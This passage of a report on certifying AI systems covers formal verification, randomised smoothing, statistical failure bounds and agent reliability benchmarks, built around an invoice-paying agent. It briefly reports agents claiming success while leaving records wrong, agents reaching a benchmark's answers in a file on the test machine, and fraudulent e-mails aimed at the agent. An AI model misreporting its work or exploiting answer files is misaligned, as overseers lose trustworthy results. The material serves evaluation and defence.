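
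The organisers tightened the rules in 2026. A counterexample can now overturn another tool's proof only if its input lies exactly within the permitted region and its output exactly violates the property on a fixed reference installation. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than one ten-thousandth, the tool that found the counterexample still gets full points, but the contradictory proof stands. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that no such rule can settle borderline cases independently of the machine used.

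A verifier can allow for rounding by widening its bounds. The developers of PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, say theirs does this on ordinary processors. The competition's organisers want verifiers to eventually output a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. Such proofs would also make it easier to trust a verifier written by an AI tool. Until then, an auditor should ask for a result from a second verifier and check that the proof covers the number format and hardware on which the network will run.

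### Small transformers and reworded sentences

Large language models are transformers, networks built around a mechanism called attention, which sets how much each token influences the others. Attention is harder to bound than ReLU because it multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input, whereas a ReLU network multiplies its inputs by constants. If both numbers equal *x* and *x* lies between −1 and 1, their product lies between 0 and 1, but interval arithmetic treats them as independent and returns a range from −1 to 1. Attention then applies exponentials and divides by their sum, which loosens the bounds further.

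The vision transformers in the competition are therefore very simple, with two or three layers. Their designers also replaced a standard step, which divides by a quantity computed from each input, with one that uses fixed constants after training. The models classify about 60% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Even when each pixel could change by at most 1/255 of its range, α,β-CROWN left 75 of 200 cases undecided.

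For text, the simplest perturbation set consists of versions with individual words replaced. If each of 50 words in an e-mail has five acceptable versions, there are 5⁵⁰ possible e-mails, or about 10³⁵. That is too many to test one by one, but interval bounds can cover them all together. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding, so the verifier draws a box around the embeddings of a word's acceptable versions and propagates all the boxes through the network. The proof covers every combination of words, along with many points in the boxes that correspond to no word. Kaulen and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues that applied interval bounds to symbol substitutions, and work by Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues on word substitutions.

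The safeNLP cases go further and include paraphrases of whole sentences. Some sentences ask whether the user is talking to a robot, and others ask for medical advice. The benchmark's designers altered letters and words, had a language model paraphrase the sentences, and turned each version into an embedding of 30 numbers. They found the smallest box that contained all versions of a sentence. The verifier has to show that a small classifier gives the same label at every point in the box.

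α,β-CROWN decided all 1,080 cases, proving 433 and refuting 647, but neither kind of result translates directly into a statement about sentences. The box comes from a finite list of paraphrases, and a tester could simply have run the classifier on each one. What the proof adds is coverage of other sentences whose embeddings fall in the same box, and nobody knows which sentences those are. A new paraphrase may fall outside it. A counterexample, for its part, may be a point that no sentence produces. The proof also covers only the small classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters, and treats the much larger model that computes the embeddings as given.

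### Obstacles for large language models

The vision-language models in the image-corruption tests had up to about 30 billion parameters, roughly 400,000 times as many as the largest of those vision transformers. At two bytes per parameter, the largest model takes up about 60 gigabytes, while the graphics card that α,β-CROWN used in the competition has 24 gigabytes of memory. More hardware would help with memory, but it wouldn't tighten the bounds, which tend to get looser with every layer, or reduce the number of splits needed to tighten them. A wholesaler that rents its model can't use these methods at all, because they need the model's parameters.

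A language model writes one token at a time, so a proof about a 200-token reply has to cover every sequence of tokens the model might write. The formula that turns the model's scores into probabilities gives every token a nonzero probability. In principle, a model that samples from all tokens can therefore write any account number, so a claim that it never writes a particular one is false unless other software restricts its output.

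Even with unlimited computing power, the tester would need a precise statement to prove, and nobody can write one for most of what people want from a language model. No formula defines all the e-mails that mean the same as a given invoice, or all the replies that would help someone do harm. The tester could use a second network to classify meaning or harm, but the proof would then be about that network's classifications, including its mistakes.

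The wholesaler's rule about bank accounts is a partial exception. Its requirement on outputs is easy to write down, since the account in every transfer must be on the supplier's record. Choosing the set of inputs is harder. A box around the embeddings of one e-mail leaves out most of what a fraudster might write. The set of all possible e-mails is easy to state, but the model alone probably doesn't satisfy the rule over that whole set, given how often adaptive attacks have broken published defences. It is far easier to prove the rule for software that compares the account number with the record before each transfer.

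## Guarantees that hold with a stated probability

Verifiers scale poorly to large networks because they must track every possible value through every layer. Two other methods only run the system and count its outputs, so the size of the network matters much less. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to one input and uses the results to prove something about every nearby input. Failure-rate testing draws random inputs from a declared distribution and puts a limit on how often the system fails on them. Both results hold only with a stated confidence. Smoothing protects against an attacker who can choose any input in a small region, whereas a limit on the failure rate assumes that nobody is choosing the inputs.

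### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier *f* and build a smoothed classifier *g* from it. To label a picture *x*, *g* adds random noise *ε* to every pixel, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, and returns the label that *f* is most likely to give the noisy picture:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \Pr\big(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big),\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

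Let *p* be the probability of the winning label, and suppose it is above one half. Then *g* gives the same label to every picture within a distance

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

of *x*, where Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the cumulative bell curve. Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. If *σ* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(*p*) is 2.33 and the radius is 1.16. An attacker could use up a distance of 1 by turning one pixel from black to white, or by changing 1,000 pixels by 8 of their 255 brightness levels.

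The proof looks for the worst *f* that fits what the tester knows. When an attacker moves the picture by *δ*, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. The tester knows only that *f* gives the winning label on a share *p* of the original cloud. The move does most damage if *f* gives other labels exactly where the moved cloud is densest compared with the original one, which is at the points furthest in the direction of *δ*. The worst *f* therefore cuts the cloud with a flat boundary at right angles to *δ*. With that boundary, the winning label's share of the moved cloud is

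$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right).$$

In the example, a move of length 1 lowers the share from 99% to 63%, so the label still has a majority. The share reaches 50% at a length of 1.16, and no other *f* with the same *p* reaches 50% at a shorter length.

The argument holds whatever is inside *f*, which can be any size and can even give random answers. In 2019 smoothing was the only certified defence known to work on full-resolution ImageNet pictures. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from *p* alone.

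### Samples, accuracy and computing time

Nobody can calculate *p* exactly for a large network, so the tester estimates it. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label, then 100,000 fresh ones to find a lower limit on *p* at 99.9% confidence, and they put that limit into the formula. With *σ* = 0.5, the radius would be 1.16 if *p* were known to be exactly 0.99. Getting 99,000 votes out of 100,000 gives a radius of just under 1.15, while 99 out of 100 gives only 0.67.

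Even a unanimous vote doesn't prove that *p* is 1. If all *n* copies get the same label, the lower limit on *p* at confidence 1 − *α* is *α*^(1/*n*), so the radius can't exceed *σ*Φ⁻¹(*α*^(1/*n*)). These are the caps at 99.9% confidence:

| Noisy copies | Largest radius | With *σ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50*σ* | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 2.46*σ* | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 3.20*σ* | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 3.81*σ* | 1.91 |
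| 1,000,000 | 4.35*σ* | 2.17 |

Ten times as much computing soon buys very little, so a tester who wants a much larger radius has to add more noise. But noise hides the picture from the classifier as well as from the attacker. Cohen and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on noisy ImageNet pictures and got these results:

| Noise *σ* | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Right label, certified to a given radius |
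|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% at radius 0.5 |
| 0.50 | 57% | 37% at radius 1.0 |
| 1.00 | 44% | 12% at radius 3.0 |

An ordinary ResNet-50 classifies about 76% of unaltered pictures correctly. The paper also reports 19% at radius 2.0 with *σ* = 0.5, but that pairing is probably a misprint, since the radius cannot exceed 1.91 at that noise level.

Cohen and colleagues certified only 500 ImageNet pictures, and each took 110 seconds. At that speed, one graphics card would need 64 days to certify 50,000 pictures. Each certificate had up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so an auditor should allow for occasional false certificates in a large batch.

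Everyday use takes less computation because the software needs only enough copies to identify the most common label. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds. The software abstains when the counts for the top two labels are too close, which happened on 12% of pictures with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000.

For the wholesaler's invoice agent, the method can be applied to scans but not to the wording of e-mails, because text has no pixels to add noise to. Even for scans, the guarantee covers only small changes. Turning two pixels of a greyscale page from black to white is a change of length 1.41, which is outside the radius of 1.16.

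### An exact limit on the failure rate

Suppose the tester runs the agent on *n* invoices, drawn independently from a declared distribution, and it fails on *k* of them. If the true failure rate is *q*, the probability of seeing *k* failures or fewer is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}q^i(1-q)^{n-i}.$$

This probability falls as *q* rises. The Clopper-Pearson bound is the value of *q* at which the probability equals *α*, which is 0.05 for 95% confidence. If the true rate were higher than the bound, a result this good would occur in fewer than one test in twenty. The earlier test with altered account numbers had 4 failures in 1,000 pairs, which gives a bound of about 0.91%.

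The 95% means that a tester who always uses this bound will state too low a limit in at most 5% of tests. It isn't the probability that this particular agent is below the limit, which would also depend on what the tester believed beforehand.

With no failures, only the first term of the sum remains. The bound and the number of trials needed to bring it below a chosen limit *q* are

$$(1-q)^n=\alpha,\qquad q=1-\alpha^{1/n},\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln\alpha}{\ln(1-q)}.$$

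At 95% confidence, the bound is roughly 3/*n*. A single failure raises the number of trials by about 58%:

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 47,437 |

The tester has to choose a column before starting. Suppose a team plans 299 trials, sees one failure and adds 174 more to reach 473. Under this procedure, an agent that fails exactly 1% of the time has two chances to pass, so it passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Repairing the agent after the failure and still counting the earlier successes is worse, because those trials tested a different system.

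The same bound applies to any system whose trials clearly pass or fail. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh, 2025) applies it to agents that choose tools. But the trials have to be independent. If 2,995 invoices come from only ten suppliers and the agent's mistakes depend mostly on the supplier's template, the test provides little evidence about how the agent would handle invoices from an eleventh supplier.

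### Multilevel splitting for rare failures

Plain sampling is wasteful when failures are rare, because nearly every trial passes and tells the tester little. Webb and colleagues instead use the score *s*, which reaches zero when the system violates the property, to see how close each trial came to failing. Their method, adaptive multilevel splitting, works as follows:

1. Draw 10,000 inputs from the declared distribution and rank them by score.
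2. Keep the top tenth. The lowest score among them becomes the first level, *L*₁.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 10,000 again, and move each copy about at random, rejecting any move that takes its score below *L*₁.
4. Rank the new inputs, set a higher level and repeat until the level reaches zero.

The probability of failure is then a product of shares that are each large enough to estimate:

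$$\Pr(s\ge 0)=\Pr(s\ge L_1)\times\Pr(s\ge L_2\mid s\ge L_1)\times\cdots\times\Pr(s\ge 0\mid s\ge L_{K-1}).$$

If six rounds each keep a tenth of the inputs and 30% of the inputs in the last round are failures, the estimated failure probability is 0.1⁶ × 0.3, or 3 in 10 million. With 1,000 random moves per copy, splitting takes about 60 million runs of the network. Plain sampling would need about 330 million runs to produce 100 failures. For a failure probability 100,000 times smaller, splitting needs about 110 million runs and plain sampling about 33 trillion.

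Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide, using 500 properties that a formal verifier had already proved or disproved. The network could violate 172 of them. Splitting found a violation of each, typically in about three seconds, while plain sampling missed the eight rarest even with 10 billion samples. On an image classifier with about 2 million parameters, the two methods gave similar results wherever plain sampling was practical.

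The estimate is unbiased only if the score varies continuously and the random moves explore each level perfectly. In practice the moves don't. If every copy stays near one kind of failure, the method can miss another kind. Cohen and colleagues chose not to use it because it seemed to lack a formal guarantee at a stated confidence. The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 describes such methods as "not sound", although any counterexample they find is genuine. The tester also needs a stopping rule when there may be no failures. Webb and colleagues stop and report zero once the running estimate falls below a chosen threshold.

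The earlier score for the invoice agent, the amount sent to unlisted accounts minus one cent, is the same on every safe run, so it can't rank those runs. A better score might use the probability the model gives to the digits of an unlisted account number, if the vendor reveals it. The agent's random replies are also a problem because the method relies on the same input always getting the same score.

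### Why testing can't show very low failure rates

Some safety requirements are far stricter than 1 in 10,000. For civil aircraft, a much-quoted limit is one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. A single copy that just met this requirement would run for an average of about 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

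Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach the same conclusion by a Bayesian route, which starts from a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with the test results. For someone who starts out with no idea of the rate, the chance that a system will run for a further time *t* after running for *t*₀ without failure is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

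A system that has run without failure therefore has a one-half chance of running equally long again without failure, so a tester who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours must first observe a billion. By the same reasoning, an agent that has handled 29,956 trial invoices without failure has only a 37% chance of getting through a year of 50,000 payments without one.

When developers fix each fault as it appears, later repairs take longer to reach and achieve less, because the common faults appear early. A repair can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini studied a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures and repairs, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated time to the next failure, and after 130 it was 70 times. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the improvement from repairs for six programs, and in each case finding the last fault alone would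 have taken at least 45,000 years.

Combining two systems and multiplying their failure rates doesn't help much either. If the wholesaler has two agents check every invoice, and each misses one fraud in 1,000, both will miss the same fraud one time in a million only if their mistakes are independent. Experiments that Littlewood and Strigini cite found that separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Using two versions made the system more reliable, but by much less than independence would imply.

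Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that testers can run quickly. An aircraft controller that handles ten inputs a second faces 360,000 inputs on a ten-hour flight, so the chance of failure on each input must be extremely small. The invoice agent makes perhaps 50,000 payments a year, and its tester can run many copies at once. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure. If each trial takes a minute, 1,000 copies would finish in 50 hours. Finding the invoices is much harder, since 3 million is sixty years' worth for this wholesaler, and generating them with a program adds assumptions about what suppliers send.

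### Prior evidence and conservative Bayesian inference

Littlewood and Strigini accept the usual reply that engineers have evidence about a system before testing it, since they know how they built it and how similar systems performed, but doubt that this evidence is strong enough. If a development method has succeeded on all ten earlier projects, someone who began with no opinion should give the eleventh an 11 in 12 chance of success, which is far below the confidence that such strict requirements call for. In one of their examples, a tester who wants an expected million hours without failure, but can test for only a thousand, has to believe before testing that the system will run for roughly a million hours without failure.

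Conservative Bayesian inference is designed to use prior evidence without exaggerating it. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate, and a prior chosen for convenience can make the result too optimistic. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes a version for self-driving cars in which the assessor makes only a limited statement, such as "the failure rate is at most *g* with probability *θ*". The calculation then uses the least favourable prior that fits the statement.

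For a test with no failures, that prior is easy to find. It puts probability *θ* on a rate of exactly *g* and the rest just above the limit *b* that the assessor hopes to show. After *n* clean trials, the confidence that the rate is at most *b* is at least

$$\frac{\theta(1-g)^n}{\theta(1-g)^n+(1-\theta)(1-b)^n}.$$

Suppose an auditor is 90% sure that the invoice agent fails at most once in 100,000 invoices and wants 95% confidence that it fails at most once in 10,000. About 8,300 trials without a failure are enough, compared with 29,956 without the prior. If the auditor is only 50% sure, the number rises to about 32,700, which is more than without the prior. Even with this method, the strictest requirements take too many trials to test. If the auditor is 90% sure but both failure rates are 100,000 times smaller, the test needs about 830 million trials without a failure.

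Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) argue that prior knowledge can bring substantial advantages for self-driving cars if the design justifies strong expectations of safety before road testing. How strong those expectations can be depends on the kind of software. An assessor may reasonably believe that a simple emergency shutdown program has no faults, but *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) points out that nobody can expect this of driving software, which relies on imperfect machine learning. The same is true of a rented language model, and an auditor who has never seen its training data would struggle to justify 90% confidence in such a precise claim. The conservative approach does help with the independence problem, because *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) obtains limits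 from failure-free tests that may be correlated.

The method is more promising when it is used to make smaller claims at first. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a developer deploys cars in stages and predicts safe operation only over a limited period ahead. Safe driving at one stage then supports a longer prediction at the next. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an agent with 29,956 failure-free trials has a 97% chance of handling the next 1,000 invoices without failure, even though its chances over a full year are poor. The wholesaler could start with a prediction for those 1,000 invoices.

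Another option is to design the surrounding system so that no single program has to be so reliable. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that never let engineers assume safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needs greater reliability must have separate safety mechanisms.

### An adversary who chooses the inputs

A limit on the failure rate can survive a modest change in the inputs. Let *p* be the distribution that the tester sampled and *p*′ the one that the agent meets in use. If no input is more than *c* times as likely under *p*′ as under *p*, then

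$$\Pr_{p'}(\text{failure})\le c\cdot\Pr_{p}(\text{failure}).$$

If a limit of 1 in 10,000 holds for last year's mix of invoices, and no invoice becomes more than ten times as common, the limit for the new mix is 1 in 1,000. Even without an attacker, the tester may not know *c*, because test invoices can differ from real ones in ways that nobody has noticed.

If a fraudster keeps sending one rare e-mail, and an e-mail like it turns up once in a billion draws from the test distribution, *c* is about a billion. The formula then gives a limit far above 100%, which is uninformative. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that their method has the same weakness, because the inputs an adversary would look for may have zero or near-zero probability under the declared distribution.

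Sampling from known attacks instead of ordinary invoices would give only an average over those attacks. Randomised smoothing avoids the problem because the defender's own software draws the noise after the attacker has chosen the picture. Cohen and colleagues note that an attacker can still choose a picture inside the certified radius that makes the vote so close that the software usually abstains. A fraudster who did this to the wholesaler's scans couldn't change the label, but could send many invoices to the clerks.

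## Faults and variation in systems that call tools

The invoice agent's behavior can change for reasons other than fraud. A database can return last month's record, the bank's software can time out, and the vendor can replace the language model overnight. Even a small disturbance early in a run can lead to a wrong payment.

### Where change enters a payment

Take a €4,200 invoice from a printing company. The agent reads the e-mail, looks up the supplier's record, compares the invoice with an open order and makes the transfer. Change can enter at seven points, even if everyone involved is honest:

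| Entry point | In this payment | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
| User request | The instruction to pay invoices that match an open order | A clerk rewrites the instruction |
| Tool list and descriptions | Four tools with named arguments | An update renames "iban" to "account_no" |
| Arguments | The account and amount that the model writes into the transfer call | The model drops a zero |
| Returned data | The supplier's record | The lookup returns a copy from before the supplier changed banks |
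| Memory | Earlier messages and notes that go back into the model's input | The software deletes old notes, including "already paid" |
| Outside state | Open orders and past payments | A clerk pays the same invoice by hand |
| Model version | The rented language model | The vendor replaces it |

Attackers can use several of the same points, as the next section explains, and a long tool list causes errors of its own.

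Some of these changes happen without anyone modifying the agent. Levy and Berger (2026), in *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry*, describe an agent that the legal department of an aerospace company built for itself. When someone asked how the department would find out if the agent stopped working correctly, nobody could answer. Levy and Berger propose a "readiness contract", a list of conditions that software checks on a schedule, such as whether each tool still returns the expected fields. The wholesaler could run such a check every morning by looking up a supplier whose account it already knows. Levy and Berger tested their prototype on only six scenarios, all of which they wrote themselves, so its detection rate in real use is unknown.

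### Scoring the whole run

When testing a classifier, the tester only has to check the label. The invoice agent, however, may report "Invoice paid" when the invoice is unpaid or the money went to the wrong account. The tester therefore has to assess the whole run, from the first message to the last tool call, including its effects on the bank account and the records.

τ-bench, a benchmark from 2024, works this way. An agent talks to a simulated customer of an airline or an online shop and can change bookings or issue refunds under written rules. The run succeeds only if the final database matches the one that a correct run would leave.

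Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, apply the idea to 507 business tasks in a benchmark called Thinkingbox. Each task has *m* checks *cᵢ*, which return 1 or 0 depending on the final state *s*, the side effects *e* and the record of the run *ρ*. The score is their product, so one failed check fails the run:

$$V=\prod_{i=1}^{m}c_i(s,e,\rho).$$

For the printing company, a tester could check that €4,200 reached the right account, that the order now counts as paid, and that nothing else changed. The last check catches an agent that pays correctly but also overwrites another supplier's record. Many failed runs in Thinkingbox ended without an error after valid tool calls, so a tester who looked only for error messages would have missed them. In about 10% of failed runs, averaged over 14 models, the agent completed an update that left the records wrong, sometimes while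 reporting success.

The final state doesn't always show whether an agent followed its rules. If the agent pays the wrong account and the bank reverses the transfer, the final balances are correct even though the agent made a forbidden payment. Testing whether the agent ever made such a payment therefore requires checking every transfer in the log, which is the reachability question from ISO/IEC 24029. Database checks also miss false statements to the customer, and Thinkingbox checks the final message in only 30 of its tasks.

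### How errors accumulate

Suppose a run has *n* steps, each step goes wrong with probability *e* independently of the others, and any error ruins the run. The chance of success is

$$(1-e)^n.$$

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, errors are independent, and a task needs all 20 of its steps to succeed, the agent completes the task about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰) and fails almost one task in five.

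The formula no longer holds if the agent can recover. If it notices and repairs a share *r* of its errors, the chance of success becomes

$$\big(1-e(1-r)\big)^n.$$

Repairing half the errors raises the figure from 82% to 90%, and repairing nine in ten raises it to 98%. But whether the agent can repair an error depends on the step. If it mistypes a supplier number, the lookup finds nothing and the agent can try again. If it sends money to the wrong account, it may not be able to get the money back, so a few irreversible steps can matter more than the length of the run.

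Errors also depend on one another. If the agent opens the wrong supplier's record at step 2, it may handle the next 18 steps perfectly and still pay the wrong company. Step-by-step scores help locate a weakness, but measuring how often the agent succeeds requires complete runs.

Tool faults accumulate in the same way. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) describes a test that injects faults with a fixed probability at each eligible step, so longer tasks are more likely to include one. At 10% per step, a task with ten eligible steps has a 65% chance of at least one fault.

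### Success on every run

An average success rate of 90% can describe very different agents. τ-bench introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all *k* runs of the same task. If *p_t* is the success rate on task *t* and there are *T* tasks, then

$$\text{pass}^k=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t^{\,k}.$$

It is easy to confuse with pass@k, the chance of at least one success in *k* runs, which rises with *k* while pass^k falls. Here are three agents with the same average:

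| Success rates across tasks | Average | pass^k at *k* = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 90% | 43% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 80% on the other half | 90% | 58% |
| 100% on nine tenths of the tasks, 0% on the rest | 90% | 90% |

The last agent is the easiest to manage, because the wholesaler can find out which invoices it fails on and send those to a clerk. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites a τ-bench result in which GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of shop tasks in a single run, but on only 25% in all eight runs. If GPT-4o had a 61% chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded in all eight runs on only about 2% of them, so it must have been reliable on some tasks and poor on others.

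Two methods of estimating pass^k can give different results. If an agent succeeds on 8 of 10 runs of a task and *k* = 5, the first method raises the 80% success rate to the fifth power, which gives 33%. The second calculates the share of all possible groups of five runs that contain no failure, which is 56 of 252, or 22%. The second method is right on average, while the first tends to overstate pass^k. *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark for data-analysis agents, uses the second method, and *Incident-Arena* (2026), which has 20 software-incident tasks, uses the first.

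The wholesaler pays most invoices once, so the number of bad payments in a year depends on the average success rate. pass^k matters more for an invoice that recurs, such as monthly rent, which the agent must get right 12 times a year. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) points out that pass^k is still an aggregate, so it doesn't show changes on individual tasks. A new model version could start handling ten suppliers' invoices correctly and start failing on ten others without changing the score.

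### Twelve measures of agent reliability

Rabanser and colleagues use twelve measures, all on a scale where 1 is best:

| Dimension | Measure | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2*p_t* − 1)² over tasks |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | Similarity between runs in how often each type of action occurs |
| Consistency | Order of actions | Similarity between the sequences of actions |
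| Consistency | Resources | Falls as cost, time and number of calls vary more between runs |
| Robustness | Tool faults | Accuracy with faults divided by accuracy without, capped at 1 |
| Robustness | Changed formats | The same ratio for renamed or rearranged data |
| Robustness | Reworded requests | The same ratio for paraphrases |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and success rate |
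| Predictability | Discrimination | Chance that a successful run has higher confidence than a failed one |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the mean squared gap between confidence and result |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a rule violation |
| Safety | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity among tasks with violations |

Outcome consistency is 1 if an agent always succeeds or always fails at a task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The three agents with 90% average success would score 0.64, 0.68 and 1. An earlier version of the study mistakenly gave 0 to every task with mixed results, which made agents look less consistent than they were, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard. Four successes in five runs now score 0.36 instead of 0.

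The 15 models come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and range from Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) to Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026). The team tested them on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, files or code. The team used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. The team also found that agents could reach GAIA's answers in a file on the test machine and on public websites, and blocked access to both before the final tests.

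GPT-4o reworded each task five times, using typing errors, abbreviations and sentence fragments. This sometimes changed the difficulty. In the paper's example, the original task is to find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, but one rewording already includes the names France and Paris. Software made the format changes by renaming data fields, rewriting dates and times, and wrapping results in an extra layer. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

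On the tracker, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% across the models, while overall reliability ranges from 0.69 to 0.87. Outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87, and the least accurate model scores 0.80 because failing every time also counts as consistent. Agents are more consistent in the mix of actions they take (0.77 to 0.90) than in the order they take them (0.58 to 0.78). Rewording remains a problem for many models, with scores from 0.76 to 0.96.

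Results also vary with the type of work. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists an accuracy of 62.8% and a consistency of 0.61 on one benchmark, and 79.5% and 0.84 on the other. On τ-bench, wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation, and most models' stated confidence didn't help identify failed runs. The wholesaler therefore can't rely on sending low-confidence invoices to a clerk.

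Twelve of the 15 models score at least 0.95 in the tool-fault test, which suggests that faults as mild as these do little harm. The software picked 20% of calls for a fault, then retried each of them up to three times with a rising chance of success. According to the published pseudocode, these retries take place before the agent sees anything, so only about 2% of calls reach it as failures (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). Nine in ten faults also come with an explicit error, such as a timeout or a refused connection. The high scores are therefore weak evidence of how the models would handle frequent faults, or wrong data that looks normal.

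Rabanser and colleagues also acknowledge that they used one agent program per benchmark, relied on a language model to judge safety, and set the temperature to zero, which may overstate how reliable agents are at other settings. Their measures also depend partly on accuracy. An agent that is right 80% of the time can't score below 0.36 on outcome consistency, while one that is right half the time can score 0.

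### Faults with and without an error message

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested whether agents notice wrong data. Six models worked on 24 multi-step tasks in simulated settings such as a file system and a travel service. In four of the five test conditions, the software injected one fault into each run: a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed argument or a plausible wrong value (for example, a number off by 20% to 60%).

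Agents treated a tool's result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, but in only 58.8% of trials with a wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where the call had succeeded, so some of the apparent detections may have been false alarms. Telling two of the models to check every result made no measurable difference. Models that reason at length before acting changed their next action more often than their ordinary counterparts, but they noticed fewer problems and recovered no more often.

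Kraishan measured recovery by comparing the final state of each run with that of a fault-free run by the same model. Two fault-free runs matched only 63.3% of the time, so the 60.4% match rate after a wrong value was only slightly below the baseline. Only a missing tool clearly lowered the match rate, to 39.9%.

The wrong values changed what the agent read but not the database, so an agent could repeat a false figure to the user and still count as recovered. The invoice agent copies what it reads into bank transfers, where the same mistake would cost money. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tests a related case by putting a wrong but correctly formatted value into a tool call and comparing the result with a clean run of the same task.

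*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) found a similar pattern with a more tightly controlled method. Its software records every tool response in a clean run, then repeats the run with one response changed. On average across five agents, 92% of runs passed when a tool timed out, returned an error, refused permission or changed its fields. Fewer than half passed when the data were stale, contradictory, irrelevant or missing without an error. When asked for India's current population, three of the five agents gave the 2011 census figure as current, although the tool's response included the year.

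Automatic retries raised the weakest agent's score on timeouts from 3 out of 10 to 10 out of 10. Its score on stale data stayed at 3 or 4, because a retry returns the same old record. Mazumder and Lia wrote the data-quality scenarios themselves and treat the results as a hypothesis, but the results from Kraishan's independent tasks support it. A more promising remedy for stale data is lookup software that checks the date of each record and rejects old copies before they reach the model.

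Retries can also do harm. Repeating a lookup is safe, but if a bank carries out a transfer and doesn't confirm it in time, an agent that tries again pays twice. The fault test by Rabanser and colleagues doesn't include this case, because in that test a call that returns a fault never runs. The wholesaler should test it separately and give each invoice a unique payment reference so that the bank can reject a duplicate.

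### Whether newer models narrow the gap

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability lags behind capability. One objection is that models will become reliable once they are capable enough, since an agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent. They reply that this holds only near 100% accuracy, and that below that level, two equally accurate agents can fail in very different ways. In their data, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

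Their newest models date from spring 2026, and several benchmarks have since run later models repeatedly. *SEATauBench* (2026) divides pass^k by average success to separate consistency from capability. The table gives this ratio for benchmarks of business tasks (Thinkingbox), audits (*FinancialAuditBench*, 2026) and software incidents (*Incident-Arena*). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came before GPT-6 Astra, and Claude Opus 5 came before Opus 5.5.

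| Work tested | Model | Average success | Success on all runs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business tasks, 20 runs | GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% | 0.80 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 22.0% | 0.36 |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 0.71 |
| Audits, 8 runs | GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 13% | 0.30 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 18% | 0.41 |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 44% | 0.64 |
| Software incidents, 5 runs | GPT-6 Astra | 59.0% | 32.8% | 0.56 |
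| | Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.0% | 26.7% | 0.49 |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 35.7% | 9.3% | 0.26 |

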